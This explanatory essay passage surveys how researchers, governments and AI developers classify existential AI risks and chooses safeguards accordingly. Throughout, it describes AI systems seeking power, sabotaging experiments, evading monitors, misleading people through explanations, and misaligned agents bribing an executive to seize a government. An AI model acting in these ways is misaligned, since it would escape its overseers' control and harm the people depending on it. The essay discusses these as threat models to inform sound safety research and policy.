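In 2021, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened. Seventy-five replied.

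The respondents divided their probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. The scenarios were a takeover by a superintelligent system, the two scenarios in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were 15% to 18% for each of the five and 25% for "other".

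Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 5% or less. They also reported low confidence, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the superintelligence scenario and Christiano's two scenarios, all of which involve misaligned systems taking control of the future. Some of that 50% may not involve power-seeking, because Christiano's first scenario can be read as a gradual loss of control in which no AI seeks power. The five scenarios also left out accidents caused by incompetent or reckless agents, so respondents who expected one had to put it under "other".

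The survey's scenarios also overlapped, and its definition of a catastrophe caused by AI was very broad. Read literally, it included a nuclear war that a safe AI system could have prevented if someone had built it in time. The researchers advised readers to treat the results cautiously.

A year later, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind reviewed ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Their *Threat Model Literature Review* sorts the accounts by technical cause and by the path to disaster. The causes are *specification gaming*, as in the boat race, and *goal misgeneralization*, as with the agent that kept collecting shields.

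| Technical cause | Through misaligned power-seeking | Through interacting systems |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | 1 | 2 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 5 | 0 |

Eight of the ten accounts involve misaligned power-seeking. In the other two, the disaster comes from many systems that people depend on and can't easily stop. One is Christiano's first scenario. Kenton and colleagues analyzed a version of it without power-seeking because that version differs most from the other accounts. Christiano's later comments suggest that he did imagine some power-seeking, so the count could be nine.

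The count measures how often researchers had written about power-seeking, not how likely it is. The review covers accounts in which the main problem is technical, so it leaves out disasters caused mainly by poor human decisions about using AI. Several of the accounts build on the same earlier ideas about instrumental convergence, so the eight accounts are not all independent reasons to expect power-seeking.

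The reviewers' criticisms are more informative than the count. They complained that Carlsmith's report says little about whether advanced systems would seek power by default, a weakness Carlsmith later acknowledged. But they found Christiano's first scenario less believable without power-seeking, because people with no opponent might keep finding acceptable ways to measure what they want. That is a good reason to treat opposition to correction as special, however many researchers share the concern.

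### How official documents divide the field

Governments and developers mostly avoid giving power-seeking its own category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists reliability and loss of control as separate kinds of malfunction. Risks to human autonomy, which are closer to the gradual scenarios, come under systemic risks.

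The developers' documents differ more from one another:

- **Anthropic** assesses its models for *sabotage*, in which a model uses its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely. Its system cards discuss recklessness separately.
- **OpenAI's** Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It lists autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards as areas for further research. Ordinary unreliability isn't a category.
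- **Google DeepMind's** Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, includes the risk that a misaligned model could interfere with people's ability to direct it, change it or shut it down. It proposes watching for *instrumental reasoning*, meaning the ability to work out what would help a model undermine human control. The company's researchers treat mistakes as a separate and less serious source of severe harm.

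Sabotage and power-seeking overlap, but either can happen without the other. A model could secretly spoil a safety experiment and gain nothing from it, or it could gain power by renting extra computers without permission, without spoiling anything.

Developers have a practical reason to prefer these narrower terms. They can test whether a model is able to copy itself or evade a monitor, but not whether it would take over the world. A framework based on abilities also doesn't require them to determine a model's goals. But a reckless agent and a power-seeking one may have the same abilities, so the framework may not distinguish between them.

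### Resilience and coalitions

Some researchers put less weight on the usual risk categories. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can control it with familiar tools such as audits, access limits and fail-safes. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. Since nobody knows which risks will prove serious, they favor *resilience*, society's ability to withstand many kinds of harm and recover.

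Better software security shows the appeal of resilience. It protects a hospital from criminals, from a reckless AI agent looking for a shortcut and from a power-seeking one looking for computers, so the hospital doesn't have to rank these threats. Resilience is less useful against a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that an AI system will have to perform reliably in less important work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. This should catch most incompetent systems, but it protects much less against a system that behaves well until it has a chance to gain power.

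Richard Ngo, who co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, proposes studying coalitions of humans and AI systems that grab power illegitimately. His proposal covers both sides of the usual distinction between misuse, where a person has the bad aim, and misalignment, where the AI system does. An executive might use obedient AI agents to seize control of a government, which would be misuse, or misaligned agents might bribe an executive to help them seize it, which would be misalignment. Both coalitions would need secrecy, access and a way around the people who could stop them.

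An advantage of Ngo's approach is that investigators can close a hidden account without first establishing whose idea it was. It also keeps power at the center of the problem while dropping the assumption that AI systems act alone. But it doesn't cover accidents or a gradual loss of control in which everyone acts legally. The Delphi category of power centralization is only partly similar, because it includes companies that grow rich and influential lawfully.

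### What the ranking changes in practice

A developer's view of the most likely failure affects what it tests and which safeguards it builds.

| Expected failure | Useful tests | Useful safeguards | Research to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Leave unneeded access within reach, or order an agent to stop and look for hidden accounts | Monitors that don't rely on the agent's own account, and protection against stolen model weights | Detecting deception and shaping what systems want |
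| Recklessness | Long, realistic jobs with forbidden shortcuts | Narrow permissions and approval for irreversible actions | Making systems respect limits under pressure |
| Incompetence | Many repeated attempts and unusual inputs | Backups, manual controls and votes among independent copies | Reliability on long tasks |
| Gradual loss of control | Measures of how much influence people still have | Human authority over critical decisions and agreements between competitors | Economics, law and the design of institutions |

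Some safeguards work against several kinds of failure. Narrow permissions limit the damage from a mistake, leave a reckless agent fewer shortcuts and make it harder for a power-seeking agent to gain a foothold. Monitors that can block an action before it happens also help in all three cases. Reports of serious incidents help other developers prevent similar ones, whatever the cause.

How well other safeguards work depends heavily on the kind of failure. A vote among several copies of a model is little use if they share a goal and all vote for the same harmful action. Asking a model to explain itself can reveal an honest mistake, but a deceptive model may use the explanation to mislead people. Measures aimed at a single agent would do little about competition that pushes every company to remove human checks.

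Suppose a developer can adopt only one of two safeguards. Narrowing the AI's permissions would prevent 30% of each kind of disaster. A better way to detect deception would prevent 80% of disasters caused by power-seeking but no others. If all disasters are equally bad, detecting deception is the better choice only when power-seeking causes more than 37.5% of them. Two experts who put that share at 40% and 90% would therefore choose the same safeguard despite their disagreement about the risk.

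Differences in severity can matter more than this disagreement about likelihood. If a disaster caused by power-seeking would be ten times as bad as other disasters, detecting deception is the better choice if power-seeking causes more than about 6% of disasters. People who think that only power-seeking could permanently disempower humanity can therefore reasonably prioritize it even if they expect accidents to be far more common.

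For most risks, the experts in the Delphi study gave governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI the greatest responsibility for addressing them, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. Voluntary action by developers may not be enough, because a company that slows down to make its systems safer bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Saeri and colleagues suggest regulation, liability and compulsory insurance as ways to change that. They didn't ask the experts which safeguards would work or how much they would cost, so an extra dollar wouldn't necessarily do the most good if spent on the risks the experts ranked highest.
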